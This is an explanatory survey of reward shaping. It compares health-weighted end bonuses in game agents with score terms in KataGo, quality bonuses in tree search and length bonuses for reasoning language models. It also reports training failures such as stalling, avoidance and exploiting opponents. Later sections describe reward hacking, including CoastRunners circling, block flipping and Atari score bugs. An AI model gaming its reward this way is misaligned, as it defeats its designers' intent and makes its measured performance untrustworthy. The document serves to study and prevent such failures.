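The variable x is the final lead in points, negative if the program loses, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. The weight w was 0.5 for the first two days of a 19-day training run and 0.4 after that.

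The remaining number, x₀, changes from move to move. Before each search, the network predicts the final lead, and KataGo sets x₀ to that prediction. For each position it reaches in the search, KataGo averages the score term over the range of final scores the network predicts and adds the expected result. It favours moves that lead to a high total.

The arctan curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides. With w at 0.4 on a full-size board, the first ten points beyond the expected lead add 0.12, the next ten add 0.08, and the step from 90 to 100 extra points adds only 0.005. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple and likely gains without making the program chase large, unlikely gains or shy away from large, unlikely losses, as a linear bonus would.

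Moving the centre to the score KataGo predicts keeps the steepest part of the curve near that score. If KataGo predicts a 30-point win, two more points add about 0.027, compared with about 0.007 if the curve were centred on zero. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so KataGo would give up at most about 1.3 percentage points of winning chance for those two points, ignoring its uncertainty about the final score.

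The score term always lies between −w and w. When w is 0.4, two moves can therefore differ by at most 0.8 in this term for a given x₀, which is equivalent to 40 percentage points of winning chance. Real choices differ by far less, because most moves lead to scores close to x₀.

Unlike a health bonus, the term also rewards a losing program for losing by less. Wu added it mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage. KataGo also plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, and the term gives it something to learn from positions where the winner is already clear.

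Wu reports no training run without the term, so we don't know how much it changed KataGo's play. Wu did test removing the side tasks of predicting the final score and the owner of each point on the board, which left KataGo 190 Elo points weaker after about two days of training. That result doesn't measure the term's effect, because the side tasks improve the network's predictions without rewarding the program for points. Chen and Xie's network has a similar task, predicting the health left after a fight.

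### Quality bonuses in tree search

A graded end reward can also help a program that does not learn at all. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by running many quick simulated games from the current position and favouring moves whose simulations go well. Each simulation normally returns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Pepels, Tak and colleagues (2014), in *Quality-based Rewards for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Simulations*, added a bonus for the quality of the final position:

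- win: 1 + a × B
- loss: −1 − a × B

To find B, the program scores the winner's final position, for instance by counting pieces. It subtracts that player's average score over earlier simulations, divides by the standard deviation, and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A win therefore returns more than 1 if it is better than usual and less than 1 if it is worse. With a set to 0.25, wins return between 0.75 and 1.25.

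Pepels and colleagues ran the program with the bonus for 5,000 games per setting, with one second of search. They tried both setting a to 0.25 and estimating it from the simulations during the search. In a separate test of 500 games per game type, they replaced the win-or-loss result entirely with the quality score.

| Game | What counts as quality | Win rate, a = 0.25 | Win rate, a estimated | Win rate, quality only |
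|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazons | Moves the winner still has | 58.0% | 64.5% | 23.7% |
| Breakthrough | Winner's lead in pieces | 71.9% | 74.8% | 35.4% |
| Cannon | Winner's lead in pieces | 63.0% | 65.9% | 45.4% |
| Checkers | Winner's pieces | 52.7% | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Chinese Checkers | How few pieces the loser got home | 60.1% | 65.7% | 48.5% |
| Pentalath | How short the loser's longest row is | 50.5% | 46.6% | 27.0% |

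The bonus raised the win rate in five of the six games, so the programs there didn't give up wins for positions with higher quality scores. The exception was Pentalath, where computing the quality score takes time that the program could have spent on more simulations, which may cancel any benefit.

This is the best evidence so far that the margin of a win helps in judging how good the play was. The moves in a simulation are hasty, so a player who barely wins one may well lose the real game, while a player who finishes several pieces ahead could have made a few mistakes and still won.

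But when the program used only the quality, without the result, five of the six win rates fell significantly below 50%, and in Amazons it won fewer than one game in four. DeepCrawl's reward, which has no fixed bonus for winning, has a similar weakness in theory, although an enemy in a dungeon game doesn't have to play as well as possible.

Pepels and colleagues also tried a bonus for shorter simulated games, reasoning that each extra hasty move makes the result less reliable. With one second of search and an estimated weight, this bonus raised the win rate to 63% in Cannon and 55% in Amazons but left it at 50% in Breakthrough. With both bonuses combined, the win rate was 73% in Cannon and 78% in Breakthrough.

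### Paying more for short correct answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. Each token it writes, a word or piece of a word, takes computing time. Many of these models write far more than they need to. One model wrote more than a page on "How much is 1+1?", using fingers, apples, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms.

That example comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems with this reward:

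- correct answer: 1 − α × s
- wrong answer: 0

The weight α sets how much length matters, and s is a length score between 0 and 1. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and the algorithm calculates the average length of the correct ones and how much their lengths vary. The score s is 0.5 for a correct answer of average length, near 0 for a much shorter one, and near 1 for a much longer one.

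A correct answer therefore earns (1 − α) + α × (1 − s), a fixed reward plus a bonus for brevity. Only the ratio of the bonus to the gap between success and failure matters, so an α of 0.2 corresponds to a health weight c of 0.5 in the usual formula.

Arora and Zanette trained each model at five values of α and tested it on GSM8K (school problems), MATH500 (harder problems) and AIME 2024 (a competition for strong students). Each cell shows accuracy, then the average number of tokens.

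| Model | α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | before training | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| 7B | 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| 7B | 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| 7B | 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| 7B | 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| 7B | 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |
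| 1.5B | before training | 76.3%, 676 | 84.7%, 5,310 | 32.0%, 16,067 |
| 1.5B | 0 | 85.8%, 1,283 | 85.3%, 3,469 | 29.7%, 13,097 |
| 1.5B | 0.05 | 85.2%, 774 | 82.7%, 2,818 | 31.7%, 9,399 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 83.2%, 688 | 81.9%, 2,692 | 32.0%, 11,570 |
| 1.5B | 0.2 | 79.5%, 296 | 82.9%, 2,350 | 28.3%, 10,429 |
| 1.5B | 0.4 | 68.9%, 151 | 73.0%, 1,716 | 26.3%, 8,879 |

The fair comparison is with α = 0, because training for correct answers alone already changes both accuracy and length. This training nearly doubled the length of the small model's answers on GSM8K and raised its accuracy by almost ten points. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

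Small weights shortened answers with little loss of accuracy. At α = 0.05, the 7B model wrote 30% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than one point of accuracy. At 0.4, it wrote 92% fewer and lost eleven points. On AIME, the same weight reduced tokens by only 16% and accuracy by about two points. The length score compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so a long solution to a hard problem isn't at a disadvantage, and here accuracy fell most on the easy problems.

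### How the losses compare with the predicted trade-off

With this reward, the earlier lower bound implies that the best policy keeps at least a share 1 − α of the highest possible accuracy. The bound is tighter if the model starts from average-length answers. These earn 1 − α/2 when correct, and no answer can earn more than 1, so the model should lose at most a share α/2 of its accuracy in making its answers as short as possible. The last column shows the worst of the six results at each weight, as a share of the accuracy at α = 0.

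| α | Equivalent health weight c | Lower bound | Bound from average length | Lowest share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 95% | 97.5% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The losses stay above the first bound and close to the second. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because both bounds assume a fixed scale for length, while the algorithm recalculates the average as the model changes. When all the answers get shorter, an answer that used to earn a large bonus becomes average. The bonus then rewards shortening the answers again, and many small trades that were each worthwhile at the time could add up to a larger loss than either bound allows. A health bonus measured against the agent's own recent average would have the same flaw, but one measured against maximum health does not.

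Arora and Zanette also prove that the length term does not reduce accuracy at any α below 1 in an idealised setting, where every problem has a correct answer the model can produce and the model can learn any probabilities for its answers. Every correct answer then earns more reward than every wrong one, and the best policy always gives the shortest correct answer. The same holds in a fight with no randomness, where the bonus only ranks the winning plans.

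Real models lose accuracy because they can't predict whether a short solution will be right, so stopping early is a risk. Arora and Zanette explain the large loss at a weight of 0.4 differently. Solutions shortened so quickly that the model probably had no time to adapt. If so, increasing the weight more slowly might have preserved some accuracy, and the loss reflects the training procedure as much as the exchange rate.

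### When answers become too short

Normalizing rewards can make the weight α almost irrelevant. Many algorithms subtract the average reward in a group of answers and divide by the standard deviation, to keep updates a similar size throughout training. If every answer to a problem is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term. Arora and Zanette work through the case where these rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The standard deviation is then α/√12, so the shortest answer gets a normalized reward of √3, or about 1.7, whatever α is. When they trained with normalization, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

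The same arithmetic applies to a small health weight c. If the agent wins every fight in a batch and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, c = 0.02 pushes the agent to save health about as hard as c = 1. An earlier calculation suggested keeping c at or below 0.1 to protect the win rate. That bound still holds for the best policy, but training may not reach that policy.

A study from 2026 shows how badly this can go. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO, an algorithm that rescales rewards in this way. One of their rewards is almost exactly the health-weighted bonus. Apart from a separate reward for correct formatting, it gives 0 for a wrong answer and this for a correct one:

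1 + 0.3 × (1 − tokens used / maximum tokens)

They trained it twice from different random starts. One run held up reasonably well on MATH-500, with 84% accuracy after 1,200 steps. The other fell to 60%, and its answers averaged 591 tokens, down from 5,553 before training.

In the second result, the training algorithm moved to a policy that earned less reward than the original model, because the bonus could not make up for the lost accuracy. With 60% accuracy, the average reward would be only 0.78 even if every correct answer earned the full bonus. The original model's 89% accuracy earned at least 0.89 before any bonus.

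The run that held up on MATH-500 did poorly on harder tests. Each cell again gives accuracy and tokens.

| Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
| Correctness only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
| Fixed length bonus, better run | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
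| Adaptive length bonus | 88.4%, 2,134 | 78.1%, 3,509 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

The loss was four points on MATH-500 but 22 on OlympiadBench, so a designer who checked only MATH-500 would have missed the larger loss. Arora and Zanette found the opposite pattern, with the largest losses on the easy tests. OlympiadBench may have lost more here because the fixed bonus measures length against the same maximum for every problem, so an answer that needs many tokens gets little of the bonus.

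The adaptive bonus in the last row is Lee and colleagues' remedy. It replaces the fixed maximum with a budget that follows the average length of recent correct answers. Its weight starts at only 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped noticeably. This resembles the constrained approach to health. Accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH-500 still fell from 78% to 75%.

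The adaptive model used about as many tokens on OlympiadBench as the model with the fixed bonus, yet its accuracy was 22 points higher, so short answers alone don't explain the loss. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) goes further and blames lost accuracy on poor optimisation instead of the form of the length penalty. Its training recipe rescales rewards over a whole batch of problems and cuts off answers that exceed a limit. It shortened answers by more than 70% while beating the accuracy of earlier methods. Because the recipe uses a cut-off instead of a graded bonus, the result doesn't show how a graded bonus would perform under it.

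Other researchers change the reward itself. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes one method that switches the penalty off when accuracy drops and another that caps the reward for brevity to keep length from collapsing early in training. The equivalent for a combat agent would be a health weight that shrinks in fights the agent seldom wins.

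### Where words and health differ

An agent that loses a fight has no health left, so it earns no health bonus. Wrong answers still vary in length, so anyone who rewards brevity must decide whether to reward it in wrong answers too. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, all eight methods that included a continuously varying length term for wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the other six. Even a weight of 0.01 was enough to cause collapse.

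Their explanation is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the answers differ only in length, and the rescaling turns tiny differences into full-sized updates. They say these updates grow without limit, but no rescaled value in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. They also assume that long wrong answers are penalized most, whereas the formula they give for the runs with small weights penalizes short ones most. The cause of the collapses is therefore less clear than the pattern.

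An agent that loses 98% of its early fights will often play a whole batch without a win. If a turn penalty is the only graded term in its reward, the agent then has a reason to lose faster. A health bonus avoids this problem because it is zero after every loss.

A model also needs words to reach the right answer, so once the obvious waste is gone, using fewer usually lowers accuracy. In a fight, avoiding damage usually helps the agent win, and the two goals conflict only in particular choices, such as the one between plans A and B. In most fights, a health bonus should therefore reduce the success rate less than a length bonus of the same weight reduces a model's accuracy. The health bonus may also be slower to learn from, because the health left depends on the enemy and the order of the cards, while a model controls when it stops writing.

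The language models also started out competent. The 7B model solved 93% of MATH500 before training, so most groups of answers contained several correct ones to compare by length. A combat agent that starts with random play rarely earns the bonus at first, so the bonus could dominate training only later.

Finally, a company that knows the price of a token and the cost of a wrong answer can work out a sensible α, but a point of health has no ready-made price.

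## Reports of combat agents that stalled, fled or took needless damage

Designers of combat agents sometimes publish accounts of training that went wrong, describing the reward, the unwanted behaviour, its suspected cause and what they changed. These reports are good evidence that a behaviour can happen but weaker evidence of its cause, because most designers changed several things together and trained each version only once. Most of the problems came from rewards given during the fight, and no designer blames a health-weighted end bonus.

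### Stalling when only health counts

The author of the Slay the Spire 2 project tried three rewards in turn, training with each for an hour or two. *Reward Shaping* reports these results for Stage 0, the project's first training stage:

| Version | Reward | Win rate | Turns per fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result only (+1 or −1) | about 5% | not given |
| 2 | Penalty for health lost, credit for killing enemies | 40–50% | more than 40 |
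| 3 | Penalty for health lost, turn penalty, result, health-weighted bonus | 70–85% | 4–8 |

The author describes all three versions as exploited by the agent, but under version 1 it simply won too rarely to learn anything.

In version 2, the agent was penalized in proportion to the health it lost and earned a small reward for each kill, scaled to the enemy's health. The author lists no reward for winning. Enemies attack when the agent ends its turn, so it learned to delay ending its turn by playing its whole hand, including useless cards. Fights that a reasonable player finishes in five or six turns lasted more than 40. Harmful status effects piled up, and the agent often lost by attrition. The win rate looked plausible for a while, and the author noticed the problem only from a graph of fight length.

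The algorithm adds up the penalties over the whole fight, so without discounting, losing 50 HP over 40 turns is penalized as much as losing 50 HP over five. The author attributes the lack of a penalty for taking longer to a reward that minimized health lost per step instead of per fight, which isn't quite how the objective works.

Discounting is a better explanation, because it makes later damage count for less. If version 2 used the project's current discount factor of 0.99, and a turn takes four or five actions, damage that comes 20 turns later has only about 40% as much weight. The lack of a reward for winning probably mattered too. Winning with 7 of 70 HP left was rewarded more than losing only by the value of those 7 HP and the credit for the last kill. An agent that expected the enemy to wear it down anyway would get a higher discounted reward by losing its HP slowly.

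Playing useless cards can't by itself explain 40-turn fights, because it makes each turn longer but doesn't add turns. The agent must also have dealt little damage per turn, perhaps because it spent most of its energy on blocking.

Version 3, the project's current reward, drops the credit for kills and adds the turn penalty, the fixed reward for the result and the health-weighted bonus. The stalling stopped, and the author credits the turn penalty with making endless stalling unprofitable. But the penalty is only 0.01 per turn, so cutting a fight from 40 turns to 6 saves 0.34, the equivalent of about 8 HP under the full reward. Turning a loss into a win adds at least 2 to the end reward alone. If the long fights were causing losses, the fixed reward for winning may have done more to end the stalling than the turn penalty did.

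The health-weighted bonus could have made the agent more or less cautious. It makes a win more valuable, which encourages the agent to finish the fight. But in fights the agent wins, it also raises the value of each HP by half, from 2/70 to 3/70, which encourages caution. The author added the bonus together with the other terms, so we can't infer its own effect from the improvement. Because the runs are so short, retraining the agent with one term removed at a time would take little time.

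### Attacks that don't have to land

A bachelor's thesis isolates the missing reward for winning more cleanly. Lee (2023), in *Adapting Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Boss Fights in Hollow Knight*, trained agents for a two-dimensional action game in which the player controls a small knight. The rewards came in three groups:

- winning: +1000
- damage: −50 for each hit the knight takes, and up to +500 in total for wearing down the boss
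- attacking: +1 each time the knight attacks, casts a spell or dashes, whether or not it hits anything

Lee trained one agent on each of the seven possible combinations for 1,000 fights against Marmu, a boss with one type of attack. The knight could take nine hits. In every tenth fight the agent acted at random, so even a perfect policy would have lost some fights.

| Rewards included | Wins in first 300 fights | Wins in last 300 fights |
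|---|---|---|
| Winning | 22 | 177 |
| Damage | 115 | 115 |
| Attacking | 0 | 0 |
| Winning, damage | 162 | 205 |
| Winning, attacking | 0 | 0 |
| Damage, attacking | 120 | 98 |
| All three | 215 | 201 |

Two agents never won. According to Lee, the agent rewarded only for attacking tried to survive as long as possible to collect more reward. The agent rewarded for winning and attacking learned the same kind of policy because it never received the reward for a win.

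A win was worth as much as 1,000 attacks, so the relative size of the rewards doesn't explain this second failure. The agent rewarded only for winning won 22 of its first 300 fights. The reward for attacking seems to have taught the other agent a habit that earned a small reward every time but never led to a win. Adding the damage rewards solved the problem, probably because the agent then earned more for attacks that hit.

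The agent trained on damage alone resembles version 2 of the Slay the Spire 2 project. Its reward tracked both sides' health but included nothing for winning or losing, and it won 38% of its fights both early and late. Under this reward, a win with one hit to spare totals +100, while a loss after removing 80% of the boss's health totals −50. Adding 1,000 points for a win widened that gap, and the agent trained with this bonus won 68% of its last 300 fights. Only the bonus differed between these two agents, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between versions 2 and 3 in Slay the Spire 2.

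In this experiment, a fairly heavy weight on health also did no visible harm. The reward for winning and damage gives 1,000 for a win and subtracts 450 for losing the whole health bar. The agent had no way to heal, so by the earlier arithmetic this is equivalent to a health weight c of at most 0.9. Yet this agent won slightly more often at the end than the one rewarded only for winning, perhaps because avoiding hits rarely conflicts with beating Marmu, the boss.

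The agent rewarded only for winning had no penalty for damage but still won 59% of its last 300 fights. An agent that has to survive to win has a reason to avoid being hit even when its reward doesn't include health.

All of these results come from one training run per reward. Lee found statistically significant differences between most of the agents, but the tests treat every fight as separate evidence and don't measure how much two agents trained with the same reward would differ. The rewards also didn't help against a harder boss, the Traitor Lord. Two agents trained from scratch won none of their 1,000 fights against it, and two that had first trained on Marmu won one each.

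### Fighters that keep their distance

Some agents stop fighting altogether. In 2021 an engineering student asked for help on a forum for the Unity game engine, in a post titled *What PPO approach is used an more*. The student had built a simple fighting game and trained agents for it through self-play. Its two fighters could move left or right, block, or make a light, medium or heavy attack. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The student wrote that the fighters traded blows for a while, then became "too scared of each other" and did nothing.

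This reward contained no health term, but two evenly matched fighters average 0 if they fight and get 0 if they hide, so they have no reason to engage.

Changing the payoffs didn't solve the problem, however. The student halved the penalty for losing, which made an even fight worth 0.25 to each side, and in other runs rewarded damage dealt and penalised damage taken. In the most promising run, which used the damage rewards and gave the agents memory, they still tended to hide at opposite ends of the map.

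The game's rules may have encouraged waiting. The student had designed the attacks to be fairly easy to counter for a player who knows the pattern, so the fighter who attacks first may be at a disadvantage. There may also have been a technical fault. One reply pointed out that when two fighters share a network, the designer has to mirror the inputs and actions so that they look the same from either side, or the network will learn nothing. Another recommended a time penalty, ending each episode at the first hit, and training first against an opponent that does nothing, but the thread ends without a solution.

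If the student had counted ties as losses, as *TABX* does, hiding would have been worth −1 instead of 0, and a fighter with any chance of winning would have done better to fight. *TABX* applies the rule to a team that trains against scripted enemies. If both sides were learning, a draw would count as a loss for both, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. That could help here, since both fighters would have a reason to avoid a draw.

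The developer linyiLYi had the same problem with a popular Street Fighter II project. According to SourcePulse's *street-fighter-ai*, a short summary of the project's code, linyiLYi used a "penalty decay" to reduce the agent's "cowardice", meaning its avoidance of combat. The summary doesn't explain how the decay works.

The penalty may shrink during training. Nguyen and colleagues, who used FightLadder's similar default settings, report that one reward coefficient falls from 3 to 1 during training and another from 1 to 0. Or the penalty may be smaller when the agent loses narrowly, like the end penalty used by Li and colleagues, which depends on the opponent's remaining health. That version would address cowardice more directly, because it would penalise an agent that attacks and loses less than one that loses without landing a hit. Without the formula, the project is evidence that avoidance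 occurs in Street Fighter, but not of what stops it.

### When both sides retreat

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) gives the most detailed report of avoidance. Nair and Karim trained a squad of five computer-controlled characters to fight one stronger opponent in a small arena. In the finished system, a language model would choose the squad's tactics every five seconds, so the characters first had to learn what each instruction meant. At the start of each training episode, the software picked one of four instructions at random (surround, rush, flank or retreat) and added a matching reward.

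The basic reward gave each character up to 0.01 per step for being close to the opponent and 0.001 for being alive. A character gained 0.5 for landing a hit and lost 1 for dying. Each survivor gained 5 if the squad won, and each character lost 2 if the whole squad was defeated. Under the retreat instruction, a character also gained more the farther it was from the opponent.

In an early run by Nair and Karim, training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps. Under the schedule they describe, this was midway through the squad's training against an evasive opponent, which constantly moves away from the nearest character. They found that both sides were retreating at once, so the squad collected shaping rewards without any combat.

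They explain that the retreat reward could fully cancel the reward for being close. They later halved it to 0.005, so it was presumably 0.01 at first. If d is the distance to the opponent as a share of the maximum, the two rewards added up to

0.01 × (1 − d) + 0.01 × d = 0.01

A character instructed to retreat therefore earned the same amount anywhere in the 30-unit-wide arena, except that it was penalized for being within 8 units of its opponent. With the survival reward, it collected 0.011 for every step it stayed alive out of range.

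After the change, the sum is 0.01 − 0.005d, so a character earns more by moving closer until it reaches the penalty at 8 units. Retreating now effectively means standing just outside that limit, well beyond the opponent's 3-unit reach but close enough to rejoin the fight.

Nair and Karim also stopped giving the retreat instruction against the evasive opponent and against a balanced one that switches tactics. Training was stable after these changes. They didn't test the two changes separately, but withholding the instruction removes the situation that caused the collapse, so it might have been enough alone.

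Nair and Karim cite the guarantee for potential-based shaping as relevant to their system, but it doesn't cover their reward terms, which depend on where a character stands at each step and not on a change in potential.

Their measure could also have hidden this failure. They judged the squad's adaptiveness by how long fights lasted, up to 120 seconds, so two sides that avoided each other completely would have received the highest score. The measure did cause a smaller problem in the final tests. With the language model choosing tactics, the squad beat the evasive opponent more often and more quickly, but this improvement didn't count in favour of the study's hypothesis because the fights were shorter.

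### Tricks that work on one opponent

Avoiding combat can also be a way to win. An agent trained on the DIAMBRA Arena platform found a sequence of moves that tricked the game's scripted opponent into letting the clock run out. The platform's developers, posting on Reddit as DIAMBRA_AIArena, said they had given no specific reward for this, and the agent had learned that it led to more reward in the long run. Standing still wouldn't have worked, because the opponent chases and beats an idle fighter.

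The developers didn't say what the reward was. If it depended on both fighters' health, as other DIAMBRA rewards do, an agent with the lead could keep it by running out the clock, while fighting on would risk it. A reward for winning alone could produce the same behaviour, which human players also show, since in most fighting games the fighter with more health wins when time runs out.

Another participant in the thread called it a classic reward hack. The developers agreed but found it useful, because a studio could use such agents to find weaknesses in its scripted opponents before players do. The behaviour would be a failure for a designer who wanted an entertaining opponent.

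The Street Fighter II agents of Nguyen and colleagues won games by repeating attacks, but this tactic worked poorly against unfamiliar opponents. The agent that made a decision every 16 frames never lost an evaluation game to Ryu, the character it had trained against, but it won an average of only about 7% of its games against the other 11 characters, with 20 games per character. Agents trained further against a new opponent switched to a different move but still repeated it.

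Nguyen and colleagues studied agents trained on FightLadder's reward, which penalises taking damage and gives a larger end bonus to a healthier winner. They expected agents that could choose how long to hold each action to react faster when their health was low. Instead, the agents kept choosing long intervals regardless of their health or how close the opponent was.

A reward that includes health therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent becomes more careful when it is close to losing. But the agents may not have needed to be careful, since repeating one move beat the opponent they trained against. The measurement also covers only the timing of decisions, so the agents could have chosen safer moves when they were badly hurt.

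SourcePulse reports overfitting in linyiLYi's project as well. The project's best-known agent wins every time, but only in the first round against the final boss, starting from one saved position. An agent can do this by memorising what works from that position, so the perfect record is weak evidence that the penalty decay made the agent more aggressive in general.

### Exposure on the last turn

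Agents can also take needless damage because the episode is about to end, as in Atlatl, a simple wargame developed at the Naval Postgraduate School. Two sides move units around a board of hexagons for a fixed number of turns. Each unit starts with 100 strength points and leaves the game if it falls below 50. A side's score rises by one for each point of damage it deals, falls by one for each point it takes, and rises by 24 for each turn, its own or the enemy's, in which it controls a city.

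Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a different reward, which they designed to balance these goals against preserving the agent's own force. At each step it is

max(change in score, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + 25 if the game has ended

This reward is never negative, so the agent receives zero when the score falls, and lost strength only reduces its later rewards. Suppose a side starts with four units, or 400 strength points, and loses 40 points. All its later gains then shrink by 10%. If it would otherwise have gained another 300 points, the damage reduces that gain by 30, close to the 40 points it loses in the game's own score. If it had only 50 points still to gain, the same damage would reduce that gain by 5.

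An even exchange of damage can therefore earn the agent a net reward. If it deals 40 damage in one step and takes 40 in the next, the score ends where it started, but the agent has received a reward of 40. Khabibullaev and Dandekar analysed this flaw in bonuses that reward increases and ignore decreases. The agent can't exploit it forever in Atlatl, because each exchange uses up strength.

Discounting weakens the protection further. Black and Darken set the discount factor to 0.93, and each move by a single unit counts as a step. Future gains therefore lose half their value in about ten moves, which is two or three turns for a side with four units. An agent has little reason to preserve strength it would need only much later.

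On the last turn, the agent has no later gains to protect. If it moves a unit into the enemy's range and the enemy takes 20 points off it, the score falls by 20 but the agent receives a reward of zero. It also receives zero if it keeps the unit back and nothing happens, so the agent has no reward-based reason to prefer the safer move.

Black and Darken say that the 25 points at the end discourage units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. But in their printed formula, the agent receives the 25 points however the game ends. In a game of fixed length, the agent gets them whether or not a unit moves into range, so they can't affect that choice. If the agent could end the game early, discounting would make the 25 points an incentive to do so, even by losing quickly, which is also not the effect they describe.

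The bonus would work as described if the program calculated it slightly differently. If it added the 25 points to the change in score before replacing negative values with zero, the reward would be 5 for the exposed unit and 25 for the protected one, apart from the small adjustment for strength. Damage of up to 25 points would then reduce the reward by the full amount. If the program instead multiplied the 25 points by the share of strength remaining, exposing the unit would reduce the reward by only 1.25 points. The program might also give the bonus only under some condition that the formula leaves out, such as the survival of the unit that moved.

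Black's 2024 dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, gives the same formula and explanation. Black calls the formula the Boron reward system, presumably after J. A. Boron, who wrote a 2020 thesis on training agents in Atlatl. Black and Darken's experiments compare two ways of showing the board to the agent. All their trained agents use the same reward, so the experiments don't test whether the 25 points change what units do on the last turn.

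Multiplying the final bonus by remaining strength would make it a kind of health-weighted end bonus, although Atlatl's agent would receive it whether or not it had won. Such a bonus would be useful here because the simulation stops after a fixed number of turns, but the commanders it represents would still need their units afterwards. At 25 points, though, the incentive would be weak. Under the game's scoring, a unit should stay back if it could deal 10 points of damage on the last turn without reply from its target but would then lose 40 to another enemy. If the program counted the two events in separate steps, the agent would gain about 10 from the attack and lose only 2.5 of its final bonus. The bonus would have to be more than 100 points at full strength to make the agent hold the unit back.

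## Unintended behaviour from proxy rewards outside combat

Agents in other fields have also earned high rewards in ways their designers didn't want. Several of these cases have simpler rewards than the combat games, which makes the cause easier to trace. Sometimes the reward favoured the unwanted behaviour, and rewriting its formula can help. In other cases the reward was sound, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, so rewriting the formula doesn't help.

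### Progress, height and points

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and steer towards a distant goal. In early experiments they rewarded the rider for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The rider went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

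A simplified version of the reward shows why. Suppose the rider earns 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and 0 when it moves away. One lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes it 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so each lap earns 60 for no progress. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000, while 17 laps earn 1,020.

However, a lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns only 0.32 per metre, compared with 1 per metre on the straight line. Circling earns more in total only if the rider can keep going long after it would have reached the goal. Ease of learning probably mattered too, since Randløv and Alstrøm noted that a bicycle is very stable in circles of a certain size. The reward has the flaw that Khabibullaev and Dandekar found in bonuses that ignore decreases, and subtracting 1 for each metre of retreat removes it.

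Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

If both blocks are 4 cm tall, the bottom face of the red block is at 0 cm when the block stands on the table and at 4 cm when it sits on the blue block. The bottom face is also at 4 cm when the red block lies upside down on the table. The height term therefore gives the same reward for flipping as for stacking, and flipping takes much less skill. Measuring the height of the block's centre would have distinguished the two, because the centre is at 2 cm when the block is on the table, either way up, and at 6 cm when it is on the blue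 block.

Toubman cites this experiment as an example of how rewards for intermediate steps can trap an agent in a locally optimal policy. The later stages of stacking may have earned the agent more reward, but once it had learned to flip the block, it had to give up a reward it was already receiving before it could find out.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent's developers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than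 human players.

No run that completes the course in the normal way can match the circling score, so the reward did favour circling. A designer might add a bonus for finishing. If the average human score is 100 and the agent's is 120, a bonus above 20 would put a typical human run ahead of endless circling. But an agent with enough time could circle first, finish late and collect both the circling points and the bonus. A larger fixed bonus wouldn't prevent that. A bonus that shrinks with time might, as might rewarding only new progress along the course.

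OpenAI also suggested that an agent trained to imitate people would finish the race because most people do, and that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It proposed learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that such a reward could transfer badly. If driving off the road is barely penalised in most racing games, an agent might treat it as harmless in a setting where it is harmful.

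Sometimes the fault is in the game's own code, where a designer would not find it by checking the reward formula. Toubman recounts an experiment by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) that trained agents on the scores of Atari games. In one game, the agent found two bugs that gave it unlimited points, one of them previously unknown.

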